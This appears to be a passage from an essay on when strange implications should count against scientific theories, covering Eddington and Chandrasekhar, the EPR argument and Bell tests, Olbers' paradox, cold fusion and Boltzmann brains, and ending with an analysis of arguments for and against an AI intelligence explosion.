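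Chandrasekhar presented an exact version of this theory to the Royal Astronomical Society in January 1935, and Eddington spoke immediately after him. *Stellar structure and compact objects before 1940* (2017) quotes Eddington's remarks. He correctly saw that, under the theory, a heavy star would go on radiating and contracting until it was a few kilometres across and its gravity was strong enough to hold in its own light, making it what we now call a black hole. Eddington thought this was "almost a reductio ad absurdum" of the formula for the electrons' pressure. He accepted that some accident might prevent this collapse, but he wanted a law of nature that ruled it out.

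Eddington could find no flaw in the usual mathematical derivation of the formula, so he attacked its physical basis, complaining that it combined relativity with a version of quantum theory that ignored relativity. He was open about having doubted the formula because of its implications before he arrived at this objection. According to MacTutor, he said at Harvard in 1936 that this "stellar buffoonery" had been enough to convince him that something must be wrong with the formula.

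Eddington did have a precedent. In the 1920s, the older physics seemed to imply that white dwarfs could never cool down. Eddington had drawn attention to the problem, and Fowler solved it in 1926 by replacing the older physics with quantum statistics. In that case a strange implication had pointed to faulty physics, and at Harvard Eddington complained that Chandrasekhar had put the stars back in the same difficulty. But one success is little evidence that such reasoning is reliable, and Chandrasekhar's formula had much better support than the older physics had.

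Support for the mass limit came partly from work independent of Chandrasekhar's. Stoner and Wilhelm Anderson had published such limits before him, according to *Anderson and Stoner Published White Dwarf Mass Limits Before Chandrasekhar* (2011), and the Soviet physicist Lev Landau also found one. Eddington also had reason to take the collapse seriously. In 1926 he had noted that, on Einstein's theory of gravity, light could not escape from a sufficiently large and dense star. For him to be right in rejecting the collapse, both relativistic quantum statistics and his own understanding of gravity would have had to be wrong in the same direction.

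Physicists answered Eddington's technical objection. Chandrasekhar and the Danish physicist Christian Møller derived the formula again in 1935 from Paul Dirac's equation for the electron, which already includes relativity. Eddington replied that he could not accept the proof. He had also asked whether the pressure of such a gas might depend on the shape of its container, and in 1936 Rudolf Peierls proved that it doesn't. Peierls later said he knew no physicist who doubted that Chandrasekhar was right. In 1942 Dirac, Peierls and Maurice Pryce published another reply, attributing Eddington's objection mainly to a misunderstanding.

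Writers often blame Eddington for delaying acceptance of Chandrasekhar's limit. Wali (1982) says in *Chandrasekhar vs. Eddington* that Eddington's ridicule kept astronomers from accepting Chandrasekhar's work for many years, and *Asteroseismology across the HR diagram* (2022) puts the delay at decades. Chandrasekhar felt that astronomers had completely discredited him, and he moved on to other subjects. William McCrea, who was at the 1935 meeting, admitted much later that Eddington's arguments had satisfied him partly because they satisfied Eddington.

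The published record suggests that Chandrasekhar's limit had a friendlier reception. The German physicist Friedrich Hund took it for granted in a long review in 1936, and other authors mentioned Eddington's objections in footnotes or left them out. Astronomers who hesitated had a good reason, because observations of white dwarfs were too poor to distinguish Chandrasekhar's theory from Eddington's and improved little in the next thirty years. Both accounts may be partly right, since Bohr and Wolfgang Pauli agreed with Chandrasekhar in private but declined to say so publicly.

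Theory had therefore largely settled the matter before observation did. Astronomers discovered neutron stars, which are smaller and denser than white dwarfs, in 1967, and found strong evidence of black holes in the following decade. Eddington was nearly right that all stars end as white dwarfs, since most heavy stars lose enough mass to fall below the limit. But he had refused to rely on such accidents, and some stars don't lose enough mass.

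### Einstein and the distant particles

In 1935, Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen published *Can Quantum-Mechanical Description of Physical Reality Be Considered Complete?* They objected to the claim that quantum mechanics leaves nothing out of its description of reality, but they did not dispute its predictions. The theory had already explained the spectra of atoms and much of chemistry.

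According to quantum mechanics, two particles that have interacted can be linked so that measuring the position of one allows an exact prediction of the other's position, however far away it is. Measuring the first particle's momentum instead allows an exact prediction of the other's momentum. Einstein and his co-authors assumed that measuring one particle cannot affect another far away, which is now called locality. If locality holds, the distant particle must have had both a definite position and a definite momentum all along. Quantum mechanics never assigns a particle both, so they concluded that the theory was incomplete.

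Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen argued that if quantum mechanics was complete, what is real about a distant particle would depend on which measurement someone makes on the near one. They wrote that "no reasonable definition of reality could be expected to permit this." Their objection resembles Eddington's demand for a law of nature to prevent stellar collapse, but it had more support. Every known force took time to travel, and special relativity seemed to forbid anything faster than light. Einstein later argued that scientists could hardly test any law if distant events might affect their experiments.

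Niels Bohr replied within months. For nearly thirty years the dispute seemed to be a matter of taste, because both sides expected the same experimental results. John Bell, a physicist at CERN, showed in *On the Einstein Podolsky Rosen Paradox* (1964) that locality itself has testable consequences.

In a later version of his argument, pairs of linked photons fly to two distant stations. At each station, an experimenter sets a polarising filter to 0°, 60° or 120° and records whether the photon passes. Quantum mechanics predicts that, for suitably prepared pairs, the two photons always give the same result when the filters are at the same angle. If neither photon can affect the other, the obvious explanation is that they left the source with matching instructions, such as "pass at 0°, pass at 60°, stop at 120°".

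Measuring at each of the three angles has only two possible results, so at least two of the instructions must be the same. If all three are the same, the photons will match at any two different angles. If only two are the same, the photons will match for one of the three pairs of different angles. So when experimenters choose different angles at random, the photons should match at least a third of the time. Quantum mechanics predicts that they will match only a quarter of the time, which no set of instructions can produce.

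Stuart Freedman and John Clauser got results that agreed with quantum mechanics in 1972. In 1982 Alain Aspect's team in France found the same while switching the settings during the photons' flight. These experiments left two main gaps. A signal might have had time to pass between the stations, and the detectors missed so many photons that the ones they caught might have been unrepresentative.

In 2015 a team at Delft in the Netherlands closed both gaps in a single experiment, using electrons in two diamonds 1.3 kilometres apart. The team combined its measurements into a number whose average cannot exceed 2 if locality holds but can reach about 2.83 in quantum mechanics. After 245 trials it was 2.42, with an uncertainty of 0.20. If locality held, chance would produce a result that high about 4% of the time, so the experiment was not very strong evidence against locality. But teams in Vienna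 and in Boulder, Colorado, did similar experiments with photons that year, and for the Vienna result the corresponding probability was below one in 10³⁰.

Einstein and his co-authors were right that quantum mechanics must be either incomplete or in conflict with locality, but they mistakenly thought that completing it would save locality. Bohm's theory completes it but keeps the instant influences between distant particles, and Everett's avoids them only by giving up the assumption that each measurement has a single result. The conflict with relativity is milder than Einstein might have feared, because the results at each measuring station look random on their own and nobody can use them to send a message.

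### What the objectors had to go on

Tycho and Kelvin had the strongest objections. They started from measurements, applied geometry or physics that their opponents also accepted, and reached results that conflicted with the theory. Anyone who could not find a mistake in their arguments should have become less confident that the Earth moves, or that it is billions of years old.

Tycho and Kelvin were both wrong because something they had not considered would have produced the same measurements. The eye and the telescope make stars look wide whether or not the Earth moves. Temperature can rise steeply with depth in an old planet with a flowing interior as well as in a young solid one. Their evidence was therefore much weaker than it seemed, but nobody could have known that without thinking of the other explanation. Kelvin had less excuse than Tycho, because he rejected the right explanation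 when Perry sent it to him.

Einstein's objection was weaker than theirs, though still reasonable in 1935. The extensive evidence for locality came from forces and signals, not from tests on linked particles far apart, so it was doubtful evidence of how such particles would behave. Poisson, if he did find the bright spot absurd, made a similar but less excusable mistake, since Fresnel's theory already explained why nobody noticed such spots in ordinary shadows.

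Eddington had the weakest grounds for his objection, since his sense of what was absurd came from ordinary stars. His precedent from the 1920s justified a careful check of the formula, which Møller, Chandrasekhar and Peierls did. After that, he had no good reason to keep rejecting the formula.

The better objections also gave other people something to investigate, whereas Eddington's proposed law of nature gave astronomers nothing to measure. Hooke knew he could answer Riccioli by showing that stars are smaller than they look, and Perry knew which of Kelvin's assumptions to examine. Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen stated their assumption about distant particles clearly enough for Bell to turn it into a test.

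## Theories that strange implications helped to defeat, and what the record shows

Strange implications have helped to show that some theories were false. People who argue that scientists are too quick to call things impossible seldom mention these cases. One of the oldest starts from the darkness of the night sky.

### The dark night sky

If the universe were infinite and unchanging, with evenly scattered stars that had always shone, the whole sky should be about as bright as the surface of the Sun. Such a universe can be divided into thin shells of equal thickness centred on the Earth. A shell twice as far away as another has four times as many stars, but each looks a quarter as bright, so every shell sends us the same amount of light. Near stars hide far ones, which keeps the total from infinitely many shells finite, but every line of sight would still end at a star.

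Arpino and Scardigli, in *Inferences from the dark sky*, show how far one would have to see. If each unit of volume contains n stars, and each star's disc has an area σ, the stars within a distance r cover this fraction of the sky:

1 − e^(−nσr)

Stars within a distance of 1/(nσ) would cover 63% of the sky, where n is the number of stars per unit volume and σ is the cross-sectional area of each star. For stars like the Sun about 3.3 light years apart, that distance is roughly two million billion light years. If stars have shone for only about 14 billion years, those whose light has had time to reach us cover less than a hundred-thousandth of the sky.

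The darkness of the night sky therefore shows that at least one of the assumptions is false, but not which one. In 1606 Kepler took it as evidence that the universe is finite, according to *Astrosociology* (2014). Edmond Halley thought that even infinitely many stars would leave the sky dark. According to *Lecture Notes in Cosmology* (2018), the German astronomer Heinrich Olbers replied in 1823 that Halley had confused a star's apparent size with its actual size. Olbers still held that the universe is infinite, and suggested that a thin medium in space absorbs the light of distant stars. John Herschel ruled this out in 1848, because the medium would heat up until it glowed too.

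In the twentieth century Hermann Bondi, who named the puzzle of the dark night sky "Olbers' paradox", proposed that the expansion of the universe weakens starlight. *Extragalactic Background Light* (2019) credits Edward Harrison with showing that expansion plays only a minor part. The sky is dark mainly because the stars have not shone long enough to fill it with light, an answer Kelvin had already given.

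Arpino and Scardigli argue that Olbers could have worked out that the stars had a beginning. If they had always existed, an infinite number of them would make the sky bright, and a finite number would have collapsed under gravity. This doesn't quite follow, because it assumes that the stars are evenly spread and do not orbit a common centre. The argument from the dark night sky was sound, but it did little to change astronomers' minds. They gave up the eternal, unchanging universe mainly because they found that the galaxies are moving apart.

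### The collapsing atom

In 1911 Ernest Rutherford proposed that an atom has a tiny, heavy nucleus, which electrons could orbit as planets orbit the Sun. But according to classical physics, a charge gives off radiation whenever it changes speed or direction. An orbiting electron changes direction constantly, so it should lose energy and spiral into the nucleus.

*Old Quantum Mechanics by Bohr and Sommerfeld from a Modern Perspective* (2025) works out how long this would take in hydrogen. An electron with charge e and mass m, at a distance r from the nucleus, has an acceleration a = e²/(mr²). It radiates energy at a rate of 2e²a²/(3c³), where c is the speed of light. Its total energy is −e²/(2r), so r must shrink as it loses energy. It reaches the centre after a time

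t = m²c³r³/(4e⁴)

which is about 16 trillionths of a second. By then it would have gone round about 200,000 times.

Atoms last longer than that, so either Rutherford's model or classical physics was wrong. The nucleus had good experimental support, because some of the particles Rutherford's colleagues fired at gold foil had bounced almost straight back. Niels Bohr therefore kept the nucleus and in 1913 proposed that an electron can stay in certain orbits without radiating.

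The same year, Charles Galton Darwin, a physicist and grandson of the naturalist, calculated that under relativity some passing electrons would spiral into a nucleus even without losing energy (*Unfamiliar trajectories for a relativistic particle in a Kepler or Coulomb potential*). Darwin thought this would turn one element into another. Since ordinary matter doesn't do that, he too suspected that the classical theory had failed.

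Boyer (2021), in *Relativity and Radiation Balance for the Classical Hydrogen Atom*, argues that the usual calculation ignores the possibility that random radiation fills all of space, even at absolute zero. An orbiting electron might absorb as much energy from this radiation as it emits. In that case, classical physics implies collapse only if empty space contains no such radiation. This might save the classical hydrogen atom, but not classical physics in general, because a classical theory of this kind obeys locality and so conflicts with the experiments on distant particles that followed Bell's work.

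### Cold fusion

On 23 March 1989 the chemists Stanley Pons and Martin Fleischmann announced at the University of Utah that they had produced nuclear fusion in a jar on a table. They had passed a current between palladium and platinum electrodes in heavy water, which contains deuterium, a heavier form of hydrogen. Palladium absorbs deuterium, and they claimed that deuterium nuclei were fusing inside it. Physics Today's *Doubts Grow as Many Attempts at Cold Fusion Fail* reported their claim that the palladium had produced more than 10 watts of excess heat per cubic centimetre for over 120 hours.

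In *Whatever Happened to Cold Fusion?*, Goodstein recalls asking a nuclear physicist about Pons and Fleischmann's claim on the evening of the announcement. The physicist replied that "if it were true, they'd both be dead." In known fusion reactions, two deuterium nuclei release a neutron about half the time, so ten watts of heat would come with about ten trillion neutrons a second. Without shielding, a person standing a metre away would receive a fatal dose in less than an hour. Pons and Fleischmann were in good health and had reported only about 10,000 neutrons per second from each cubic centimetre, a billion times too few. By May they no longer trusted even that measurement.

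Chemists at Utah suggested that the nuclei were fusing into ordinary helium, with the palladium absorbing the energy. Fusion produces ordinary helium only about once in ten million times, and it then gives off a powerful gamma ray. Inside palladium, this rare outcome would have to become the normal one and the gamma ray disappear. Goodstein objected that a nuclear reaction finishes about a billion times faster than anything can happen in a metal crystal, so the metal has no time to affect it.

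It was also hard to see why the nuclei would fuse at all. The Energy Research Advisory Board's *Cold Fusion Research* (1989), a report to the US government, noted that deuterium gas with the mass of the Sun would produce about one fusion a year at ordinary temperatures. Deuterium atoms in palladium are more than twice as far apart as in a molecule of the gas. For the claims to be true, the fusion rate would have to be at least 10⁴⁰ times higher than theory predicted.

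Even so, many physicists took the claim seriously at first. In 1986 researchers discovered a new kind of superconductor, a material that conducts electricity without resistance, and others soon made versions that worked at temperatures physicists had thought impossible. Laboratories around the world tried to reproduce the Utah results. The board's report lists 18 groups that had published heat measurements or submitted them for publication. Five had found excess heat and 13 had not. The board concluded that the evidence for a new nuclear process was not persuasive, but added that nobody had disproved every claim.

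Messinger, Metzler and Price (2026), some of whom work on cold fusion, argue in *Gatekeeping* that scientists dismissed it too quickly. They point out that Pons and Fleischmann had published too few details for anyone to repeat the experiment exactly, so failures to find heat proved less than critics claimed. This is a fair criticism of the failed attempts, but it does not explain the missing neutrons.

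They also argue that a cheap source of clean energy would be so valuable that the board should have asked for convincing evidence *against* cold fusion before turning down special funding. The possible benefit is a good reason to pay for more experiments, but it doesn't make success more likely. Government reviewers in 2004 came close to this position. According to Greco (2021), in *Review of 1989 and 2004 DOE Reports*, most found the evidence inconclusive, but nearly all thought agencies should consider individual, well-designed proposals.

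Later research has not supported the original claim. Google funded about 30 researchers to look for cold fusion, and in 2019 they reported finding no evidence of it. In 2025 a team in Canada fired deuterium ions at palladium and raised the rate of fusion by 15% by using electrochemistry to pack more deuterium into the metal. But Physics World's *Electrochemical loading boosts deuterium fusion in a palladium target* (2025) notes that the process uses far more energy than it produces. Ball, in *Has the case for fusion gone cold?*, adds that the experiment was nothing like the one in Utah, because the beam causes fusion even without the electrochemistry.

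The missing neutrons show that ordinary fusion did not produce the heat. A new kind of fusion could produce heat without the neutrons, but it would have to happen vastly more often than theory predicts, nearly always produce ordinary helium, and give off no gamma rays. Each of these is surprising, and a measurement error explains the heat without any of them.

### Boltzmann's fluctuation

Entropy is a measure of disorder. Gas spread evenly through a room has higher entropy than the same gas squeezed into one corner. In the nineteenth century Ludwig Boltzmann explained that entropy tends to rise because there are far more disordered arrangements of particles than ordered ones. Entropy can also fall by chance, but the probability of a fall of size S is proportional to e^(−S).

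In the 1890s Boltzmann suggested that the universe might be infinitely old and almost everywhere in complete disorder, and that the order around us might be a rare fluctuation. Arthur Eddington found the flaw in 1931, as Carroll (2017) recounts in *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad*. Small fluctuations are enormously more common than large ones. A fall in entropy of 100 units, for example, is about 10⁴³ times as probable as a fall of 200. So if our surroundings were a fluctuation, they should contain no more order than an observer needs to exist. Richard Feynman later predicted from this that we should find a mess whenever we look at a new part of the world. Astronomers instead keep finding more stars and galaxies.

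A single brain might be the smallest fluctuation that could notice anything. It would form by chance, with false memories, and soon fall apart. Physicists call these Boltzmann brains. Carroll estimates the chance of one forming at about e^(−10⁶⁶), which is negligible over the present age of the universe. But if the universe lasts long enough and such fluctuations continue, these brains will eventually outnumber ordinary observers by an enormous factor. Some physicists worry that the standard model of cosmology has this implication, because it allows the universe to last forever at a temperature slightly above absolute zero.

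Carroll thinks that seeing we are not floating brains doesn't rule out that we are fluctuations, because larger fluctuations would also produce people with arms, offices and telescopes. In a universe that fluctuates forever, nearly everyone with exactly our memories and surroundings would be a fluctuation. Waiting a minute to see whether the world is still there doesn't help, because nearly everyone who remembers having waited would be a fluctuation too.

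Carroll himself objects that the theory undermines its own evidence. People believe modern cosmology because they remember observations and calculations that support it. If these people are fluctuations, their memories are accidents and give them no reason to believe it. Carroll calls such a theory "cognitively unstable", meaning that it cannot be both true and justifiably believed. He recommends giving it a credence at or near zero.

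The first part of this argument is stronger than the recommendation. Suppose a reader finds a page with the sentence "a machine chose these words at random." The sentence could be true, but if it is, the page is no evidence for it. The reader should return to the credence they had before finding the page, which need not be zero. Carroll likewise accepts that we might be fluctuations, and he defends his low credence partly on practical grounds.

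Don Page replies in *Bayes Keeps Boltzmann Brains at Bay* (2017) that ordinary probability theory is enough. If a theory predicts that Boltzmann brains outnumber ordinary observers by a billion to one, and that hardly any of the brains have orderly experiences, then under that theory an observer has only about a one-in-a-billion chance of having an orderly experience. Our orderly experience is therefore strong evidence against the theory.

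This treats us as a random choice from all observers, which Carroll rejects because it can produce conclusions about places nobody has looked at. In an example from James Hartle and Mark Srednicki, biologists think there is a 50% chance that a trillion intelligent creatures live on Jupiter. If we are a random choice from all the intelligent beings in the solar system, our being human lowers that chance to below 1%, although nobody has visited Jupiter. That seems wrong, but Carroll avoids it by considering only observers who have the same evidence as we do, and then no observation can count against the theory.

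*Realism about the external world* (2026) raises a different objection, that asking whether you are "actually" an ordinary observer or a Boltzmann brain is a category mistake. On this view, a person is a state of information that both kinds of matter can represent. But *On the significance of Wigner's Friend in contexts beyond quantum foundations* (2024) points out that a theory predicting too many Boltzmann brains may have a problem even if we can be sure that we are not among them.

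Modern cosmology may not imply that Boltzmann brains form. Carroll notes that the distant future might settle into a state in which nothing fluctuates, depending on how one understands quantum mechanics. If so, cosmologists can reject Boltzmann brains without giving up their theory.

### Why these objections worked

The objections to the eternal universe, the classical atom and cold fusion relied on observations that people could make without first settling whether the theory was true: the sky is dark, atoms last, and Pons and Fleischmann survived their experiments. Feynman's objection to Boltzmann's fluctuation also relied on such an observation. Carroll's objection instead removed the reason for believing the theory, and did not need an observation to contradict it.

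Observation supported Eddington's objection to Boltzmann's idea in 1931, since anyone could see that the universe contains far more order than the theory predicted. He had no such evidence when he objected to Chandrasekhar's collapsing stars four years later, because nobody had seen how a very heavy star ends.

A conflict with observation isn't always enough to refute a theory, as Tycho's mistake about the width of stars showed. Such an objection is only as strong as the case against other explanations of the observations. Herschel's case against Olbers's absorbing medium was strong because it relied only on basic physics.

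### What historical examples can prove

At a workshop on cold fusion in October 1989, the physicist Edward Teller remarked that the history of science is full of things that happened after people had called them impossible. He was right, and such examples show that strange implications do not always refute a theory. But to know how much these implications should lower confidence, we also need to know how often false theories have them.

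Suppose scientists propose 1,000 theories, of which 100 are true. Strange implications turn up in 30% of the true theories and 60% of the false ones. (These numbers are invented.)

| | Strange implication | No strange implication | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| False | 540 | 360 | 900 |
| Total | 570 | 430 | 1,000 |

In this example, 100 of 1,000 theories are true, so a theory has a 10% chance of being true before anyone looks at its implications. Of the 570 theories with a strange implication, 30 are true, or about 5%. Of the 430 without one, 70 are true, or about 16%. True theories are half as likely as false ones to have a strange implication (a likelihood ratio of one half), so finding one is evidence against a theory. Historians could still cite 30 true theories with strange implications.

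We would see the same 30 successes even if strange implications were quite different evidence about whether a theory is true. In the next table, the successes stay fixed and only how often false theories have strange implications changes.

| False theories with a strange implication | Strange and true | Strange and false | Chance that a strange theory is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30 | 540 | 5% |
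| 30% | 30 | 270 | 10% |
| 10% | 30 | 90 | 25% |

In the middle row, strangeness is no evidence either way, and in the last row it counts in a theory's favour. A reader who knows only about the 30 vindicated theories can't tell which row describes the real world.

Selective memory makes this worse. Suppose that in the first case, historians write about all 30 vindicated theories but only one in a hundred of the 540 failures. Their readers would see about 35 strange theories, 30 of them true, and may conclude that strange theories are usually right. A list of successful objections, such as the dark sky and the missing neutrons, is just as selective in the other direction.

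An unbiased study would have to choose its theories without knowing how they turned out, for instance by taking every theory proposed in certain journals in a certain decade. Judges who didn't know the outcomes would rate how strange each theory's implications had seemed at the time. Rating past strangeness is difficult because ideas become familiar. Black holes, for example, no longer seem strange to people who grew up reading about them. The study would also have to track theories that nobody ever tested.

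Even a complete list would leave two problems. First, scientists may stop working on a theory because it sounds absurd, and then nobody finds out whether it was true. Messinger and colleagues think this nearly happened to cold fusion. Second, scientists spend much longer working out the implications of successful theories than of failed ones. Quantum mechanics has had a century of such attention, so we may know of many strange implications partly because the theory is successful.

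Psychologists have done something close to such a study on experimental results. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration reported its attempts to repeat 100 studies from three psychology journals, and had people rate how surprising the original findings were. The more surprising findings tended to hold up less often. These were single findings, not theories, and a failed repetition does not prove that the original was wrong. But the sample included ordinary findings that historians would not have remembered.

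## Objections to sudden AI progress that rest on its strangeness

Scientists have settled most of the cases in the last two sections, but nobody yet knows whether there will be an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI progress accelerates sharply because AI systems are improving AI systems. Many people reject the idea because it sounds like science fiction. Some critics also have evidence against it, and the two objections are easy to confuse.

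### From better machines to an explosion

In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that would far surpass any person at every intellectual activity, including designing machines. Since it could design better machines than people can, Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century, according to organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*.

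Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, divides the argument into three premises:

1. There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. If there is, there will soon be AI more intelligent than any human.
3. If there is, there will soon be AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

Each premise assumes that no war, ban, lack of interest or other obstacle gets in the way. Chalmers supports the first by arguing that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people should be able to produce it on purpose. He supports the second by arguing that engineers can usually improve a program or learning method soon after they get it to work.

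The third premise depends on what he calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation of AI is 10% more intelligent than the one that designed it, then after 49 generations the systems are more than 100 times as intelligent as the first. But if the gain halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, they never become more than about 21% more intelligent than the first.

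Chalmers regards diminishing returns of this kind as a serious obstacle, but he finds the proportionality thesis plausible. He notes that Alan Turing's design abilities differed fairly little from an average person's, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), David Thorstad objects that this is a single example from the beginning of computing, when many easy discoveries remained. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but worse at designing computers. Both objections are sound, but the first matters more because an explosion needs proportionate gains over many generations.

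Faster computers could also speed up the process. Chalmers quotes a 1996 argument by Yudkowsky that starts from computing speed doubling every two years. If AI systems did the research and ran on the computers they were improving, the next doubling would take them one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would then fit into four years. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that this kind of progress would probably end when the time between generations couldn't get any shorter. If building a new generation always took at least a month, for example, progress would settle at one doubling a month.

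### When a feedback loop accelerates

Good's "unquestionably" was too strong, because whether AI research accelerates depends on which of two opposing effects is larger. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models research done jointly by people and AI systems. The model tracks algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers need half as much computing power to train a system of the same ability. Better algorithms make AI systems more capable, and more capable systems find more improvements. But each improvement may also make the next one harder to find.

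Let E be the percentage by which the rate of new improvements rises when efficiency rises by 1%, with no increase in human researchers or computers. E includes both effects. If E stays constant, the growth rate of efficiency is proportional to efficiency to the power E − 1. The table shows the results if the first doubling takes a year.

| E | Each doubling takes | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|
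| 0.5 | 41% longer than the last | Progress keeps slowing |
| 1 | As long as the last | Efficiency doubles every year |
| 1.1 | 7% less time than the last | Infinite efficiency after about 15 years |
| 1.5 | 29% less time than the last | Infinite efficiency after about 3.4 years |

Efficiency can't become infinite, so E would have to fall at some point. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes that growth in nature usually follows an S-shaped curve, which rises steeply and then levels off.

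Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate of whether AI research has passed the threshold at which it accelerates without further inputs. They measure capability with an index that combines the results of many tests, and calculate that the threshold is met if a one-point rise in the index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the current effect is about 9%, which is below the threshold but has been rising. The estimate relies partly on engineers' own reports of how much AI helps them, so the true figure could be well above or below 9%.

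Passing the threshold might also produce only what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose training uses half its computing power on one process and half on another. If AI systems make the first a thousand times more efficient but can't improve the second, developers still need just over half the computing power they needed before. Progress then stalls until something improves the second process.

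### Fast, accelerating or sudden

Someone who calls an intelligence explosion absurd may doubt any of three separate claims: that progress will be fast, that it will accelerate, or that it will jump. If AI ability doubled every month for years, progress would be extremely fast, but the doubling time would not shorten. If E were 1.1, progress would accelerate, but efficiency would have to grow a thousandfold before the doubling time fell by half.

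A jump in this sense is a discontinuity, meaning a rise in a measured trend equal to many years of progress at the earlier rate. If the best score on a test has been rising by two points a year and a new system raises it by 20 points at once, that is a discontinuity of ten years. (Thorstad uses the word differently, for a fundamental break in human history, which could come about through smooth growth.)

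The AI researcher Paul Christiano argued in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) against expecting a sudden jump in AI progress. He reasoned that before anyone builds an AI system that can transform the economy, someone will build a slightly worse one that can still change it a good deal, and companies will use it. He therefore expected world output to double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. World output now takes roughly two decades to double, so even this "slow takeoff" would be faster than any growth in recorded history.

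Christiano doubts that AI progress will jump suddenly. Many companies are looking for profitable uses of AI, so they have an incentive to build every useful intermediate system. This argument does not depend on how strange a jump would be. It is weaker where an intermediate version is worthless, like a bridge that reaches nine-tenths of the way across a river.

Yudkowsky has compared self-improving AI to a nuclear reactor, where a chain reaction dies out if each fission causes fewer than one further fission on average and grows if it causes more. The feedback loop in AI research has a similar threshold at E = 1. But efficiency grows almost identically at first whether E is 0.99 or 1.01, so crossing the threshold would not by itself produce a jump in ability.

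### Thorstad's five reasons

*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) sorts criticisms of the intelligence explosion into doubts about growth, possible bottlenecks, limits on self-improvement, and complaints about how people present the dangers. The last are irrelevant to whether an explosion will happen. Thorstad focuses on growth and disputes the claim that AI's general intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

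Thorstad begins with the principle that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. A thousandfold increase in intelligence would take almost 350 years at 2% a year, and 20 years if intelligence doubled every two years. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, it takes less than 18 months. Thorstad uses "extraordinary" to mean having a low prior probability. The principle therefore lowers the starting credence in an intelligence explosion but is not evidence against one. If the starting credence is low because research gets harder and growth runs into limits, lowering it again for those reasons would be double counting.

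His second reason, that good ideas become harder to find, does provide independent support. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, but by the 2000s they approved fewer than one. Chipmakers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip, but they had to spend far more on research to do so because its productivity fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014.

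Unlike progress in these other fields, where people did the research, progress in AI can add researchers, because AI systems can do AI research themselves. *When Does Automating Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) finds that automating research tasks offsets diminishing returns. Thorstad answers that the easy discoveries run out no matter who is looking for them. Both points are correct, so whether progress speeds up depends on whether AI systems' capacity for research grows faster than the amount of research each advance requires. Suppose each doubling of efficiency also doubles the amount of research AI systems can do in a given time. If the next doubling requires 1.5 times as much research as the last, it will take three-quarters as long. If it requires three times as much, it will take 1.5 times as long.

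Bottlenecks are also a reason to doubt sudden AI progress, independent of how strange it would be. If AI systems could do nine-tenths of a process instantly but could not speed up the rest, the whole process would be only ten times faster. Cunningham and colleagues list several possible bottlenecks in AI research, including human judgment, data, and computing power for experiments. They cite an estimate that experiments took up 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024. This is good evidence against unlimited acceleration. But a tenfold speed-up would still fit ten years of research into one, so a bottleneck of this size would not rule out very fast progress.

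The same is true of Thorstad's fourth reason, physical limits. The best circuits have transistors only about ten times as wide as an atom, and new chip factories cost billions of dollars. Chalmers had already accepted that physics limits both speed and intelligence, but he doubted that human thinking was close to those limits. How quickly AI systems could approach them is a separate question.

Thorstad's last reason is that intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding, exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in performance.

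This evidence depends heavily on the measure. Every extra 400 points in a chess rating multiplies a player's odds against the same opponent by about ten, so a player whose rating rises steadily is improving exponentially by another reasonable measure. Chalmers noted that whether there is an "explosion" can depend on the scale used for intelligence. Cunningham and colleagues partly avoid this problem by asking how much a more capable system adds to research, which doesn't depend on the scale.

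Thorstad also examines Bostrom's argument in *Superintelligence* (2014), which divides the effort put into improving AI by the difficulty of improving it. To get explosive growth, Bostrom supposed that computers had been doubling in ability every 18 months with roughly constant effort, which would mean progress was getting easier. The eighteenfold fall in the productivity of chip research suggests it was getting harder. Bostrom also suggested that a single software insight might produce superintelligence in one leap, but Thorstad replies that he gave no evidence for this. Such a leap is possible, but nothing in the model of gradual feedback makes it likely.

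### What counts as normal growth

Whether an explosion in AI progress would be extraordinary depends on what one compares it with. In *Economics of the Singularity* (2008), the economist Robin Hanson divided human history into three eras. The hunter-gatherer economy doubled about every 225,000 years. The economy doubled about every 900 years after people took up farming, and it has doubled about every 15 years since the Industrial Revolution. Growth became about 250 times faster with farming and about 60 times faster with industry. Another speedup of this size would shorten the doubling time to between three weeks and three months.

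On this view, sharp acceleration is rare but has happened twice in about 12,000 years, which suggests a chance of less than 2% per century. But Hanson also noted that output grew by a factor of a few hundred in each era before the next began. World output has already grown more than a hundredfold since 1750, so counting by growth instead of years suggests that another change could come within a century or so. Two cases are too few to show which method is better, and Hanson said only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new era.

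Hanson used the same history against Yudkowsky in a 2008 debate. Yudkowsky thought a single AI project might quickly overtake the rest of the world. Hanson replied that economic growth comes from many small innovations, which spread as firms trade with and copy one another. Farming and industry spread over large regions, and no small group left everyone else behind within weeks. History therefore makes acceleration less strange but gives no precedent for one project suddenly overtaking everyone else.

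A reader of *Summary*, an Effective Altruism Forum outline of Thorstad's paper, makes a similar appeal to history. The reader cites research suggesting that long-run economic growth has followed a hyperbolic curve, with the growth rate rising as the economy grew. If so, expecting the curve to continue is not extraordinary.

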